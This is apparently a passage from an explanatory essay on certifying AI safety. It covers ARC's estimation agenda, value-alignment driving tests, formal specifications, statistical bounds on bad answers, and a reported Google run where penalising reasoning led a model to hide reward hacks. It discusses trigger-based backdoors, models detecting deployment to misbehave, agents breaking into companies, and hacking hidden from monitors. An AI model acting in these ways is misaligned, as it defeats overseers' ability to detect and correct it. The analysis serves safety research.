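For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms, partly because the final weights might not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and if a network were scrambled this way, no one could recover its structure from the final weights alone.

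The same researcher says the plan needs "something to align to", meaning a well-defined function, however slow to compute, that scores outputs or states of the world. ARC has spent very little time on it lately, and he calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. Such a function would have to distinguish an AI that improves the world from one that persuades its user that the world has improved. So ARC has made progress on complexity but still lacks the specification.

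Engineers who had a reliable detector might not need the estimate, because they could run the detector on every action the AI proposes and block the bad ones. The estimate would be useful where the detector is too slow to run live, or where blocking an action is itself dangerous. If engineers train the model to lower the estimate, they need both a sound way of estimating and a detector that stays reliable under that training.

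### A driving test for values

An overseer might also be able to check alignment with a few well-chosen questions, if the engineers already know enough about how the AI makes decisions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is possible in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a robot exactly aligned with a person if everything it does is the best action under the person's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world. They compare their test to a driving test that any robot could take.

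The main theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function of its own. It also assumes that the robot's and the person's reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, so they can differ only in the weights.

A garden robot shows how little the tester then has to ask. The features are metres of path and metres of flower bed, and the owner's weights are −1 and −10. The robot can take 9 metres of path, or a short cut with 3 metres of path and 2 metres of flower bed. The owner scores these at −9 and −23 and prefers the path. If the robot's weights are a for path and b for flower bed, it agrees exactly when

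9a > 3a + 2b, or b < 3a.

If these are the only two routes, asking the robot which it prefers shows whether it is aligned in this garden. A real environment gives many such inequalities, but most are redundant. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot has to cross an island to a goal without stepping in the water, and two questions are enough to check the alignment of any robot that meets the assumptions.

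The inequality has to be strict because a robot with both weights at zero is indifferent between the routes and might take either. Every behaviour maximises a reward that is always zero, so every behaviour is rational in the formal sense. Rationality alone therefore rules out nothing, and most of the constraint comes from the shared features.

The test is also most fragile here. A robot's reward function might include a third feature, whether the owner is at home, so that it tramples the flower beds only when she is out. It would still answer the question about the two routes correctly, because the question describes only path and flower bed. The proof is valid, but its assumption is false for this robot, as it is for a model that behaves well only until it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

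Brown and colleagues accept that shared features are their biggest assumption. They reply that the features can be arbitrarily complex, including ones learned by a neural network, and that robots can sometimes detect when a person's choices don't fit the robot's features. This helps when the robot's features leave out something the person cares about, but not much when the robot's reward depends on something the person has never considered. The test also assumes that the robot's answers truthfully report its reward function, which is a strong assumption about a system that may have an incentive to pass.

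Without the assumptions, the guarantee disappears. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can only watch a robot's actions, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, even in a world with finitely many states. A robot that picks its actions at random may pick the right one every time, although with four possible actions, one of them right, it would pass ten checks only about once in a million attempts. A robot that errs once in a million actions is much more worrying, because it would pass a thousand checks 99.9% of the time. The result rules out only certainty, so a tester who accepts a small chance of error can still learn something.

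A robot that passes an alignment test in one garden may not be aligned in another. For example, a robot with weights −1 and −4 meets the condition b < 3a, but in a garden where crossing 1 metre of flower bed saves 5 metres of path, it cuts across the bed and the owner would not. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in infinitely many others with the same states and reward function. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete plan of action in both tests, and the robot must still be rational.

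The owner of the garden could write down her two weights, but most people can't write down weights for what they care about. Brown and colleagues also tried learning the weights from a person's choices between pairs of short drives in a simulator, then generating a test from them. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these had only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%. So people can supply a specification by choosing between examples, at least when researchers have already decided which features of a drive matter, but 72% accuracy is too low for a certificate.

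### Attacks that nobody listed

In ordinary software, a good specification can rule out dangers its author never thought of, as formal verification projects such as the seL4 microkernel have shown. This matters because attackers keep inventing ways to inject their own code into running programs, and no defender can list them all.

An online service that adds positive numbers might have the specification that its output is always positive. If some attack, known or unknown, let an outsider run any code inside the service, the outsider could violate the specification by making the service output zero. A proof that the service always meets the specification therefore also proves that no such attack exists. The specification doesn't have to mention attacks, as long as it forbids at least one thing that an attacker with full control could do.

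The argument covers attacks that give full control but may not cover weaker ones. For example, an attacker who could only swap one positive answer for another might make the service answer 7 when asked for 2 + 2, which still satisfies the "always positive" specification. The full specification, that the output is the sum of the inputs, rules this out because it allows only one answer for each input. Unless they also cover timing, neither specification prevents the service from leaking secrets through its response time.

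Specifying correct behaviour works for software components because that behaviour is often much shorter to state than the list of ways to break them. For example, an addition function "returns the sum". Engineers can also formalise the rules of the machine a component runs on, and they can see the component's whole effect in its output.

An open-ended agent has many acceptable ways to act, and an attacker could exploit any of them. A shopping agent might have a proof that it never spends above a credit limit. The proof would rule out any attack that gave an outsider complete control of its purchases, since the outsider could overspend, but it would not rule out an attack that made the agent buy an overpriced kettle every week. A stricter rule that the user must approve every order would let the user reject the kettles, but it would also make the agent less useful, and a misleading description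 could still persuade the user to approve one.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The Claude models that broke into real companies were running as their developer had built them. A full specification of right behaviour would have excluded those break-ins along with every attack, just as the full specification of the adding service excludes all wrong sums. But nobody has such a specification for agents. Specialists who make the argument concede that a superintelligent system would probably have too much freedom for a concise specification. They expect the method to protect the software around a learned model, but they know of no way to prove in advance that the model won't surprise anyone. The proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which specify permitted states of a power grid or a cold store, stay within the same limits.

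### Bounding the rate of bad answers

Sampling lets engineers use human judgement without turning it into a formula. They define a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, and ask people whether the model's answers are acceptable. If people find no bad answers in 10,000, the rate of bad answers over that distribution is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If they find 12, it is below about 0.19%. Because the prompts are drawn at random, these bounds apply to the whole distribution, and nobody has to work out how people would judge the other prompts.

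This is a certificate in the statistical sense, like the bounds in randomized smoothing, and it can cover an enormous set. A template with four blanks and a thousand phrases for each blank generates a trillion prompts, and 10,000 samples bound the rate of bad answers across all of them. But a rate of 0.03% would still allow bad answers to 300 million of those prompts, and an attacker needs only one. Randomized smoothing turns a rate into a guarantee about every nearby picture by averaging over noise. This works because a majority vote among labels is itself a usable label, but nobody has an equivalent for an agent's actions.

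The bound also holds only for the distribution that the engineers sampled. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers the most favourable case, where use is statistically identical to training. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand and the model behaved acceptably n times in a row, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After a million acceptable results, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 uses and 50% for the next million. A model could invalidate even this estimate by detecting a difference between training and use, often from the date alone, and misbehaving only in use.

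Judging answers also takes time. At a minute each, 10,000 answers take one person about 21 working days, a small expense for a company that makes AI models. Certifying a rate below one in a billion would require three billion answers, or roughly 25,000 years of full-time work. Wu and Hilton's kind of estimation is meant for rates this low. Without it, engineers have to replace the people with an automatic judge, and the certificate then bounds the rate of answers that this judge rejects. If the judge misses one bad answer in ten at random, the bound on bad answers rises only from 0.03% to about 0.033%. But if it always misses one kind of bad answer, the certificate doesn't limit how often that kind occurs.

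### Training against the judge

A judge's blind spots matter more once a model trains against it, and Google has described a case where this happened by accident. The training run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the designers didn't intend. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write there. (Anca Dragan was also one of Brown's co-authors on the driving test.)

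Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone judging the model by what it wrote would have thought it was improving. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking itself also grew by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model never mentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

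It was one small run, separate from any model Google released. The penalty seems to be the cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

No certificate was involved, but a statistical certificate for "the model rarely writes about taking shortcuts", a property that a program can check, would have kept improving while the model cheated more. This can happen whenever the certified property is a substitute for the one people care about. Training image classifiers against a certified bound doesn't have this problem in the same way, because a certified upper limit on the worst-case error does limit how often an attacker within ε can make the network depart from the original labels.

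Engineers can protect a judge by keeping it out of training and using it only to evaluate the finished model, though they will be tempted to retrain until a model passes. This protection isn't available in Christiano's third route or ARC's plan, because both train the model against the catastrophe-checker. Both need a checker that stays accurate while a capable model in effect learns to get past it.
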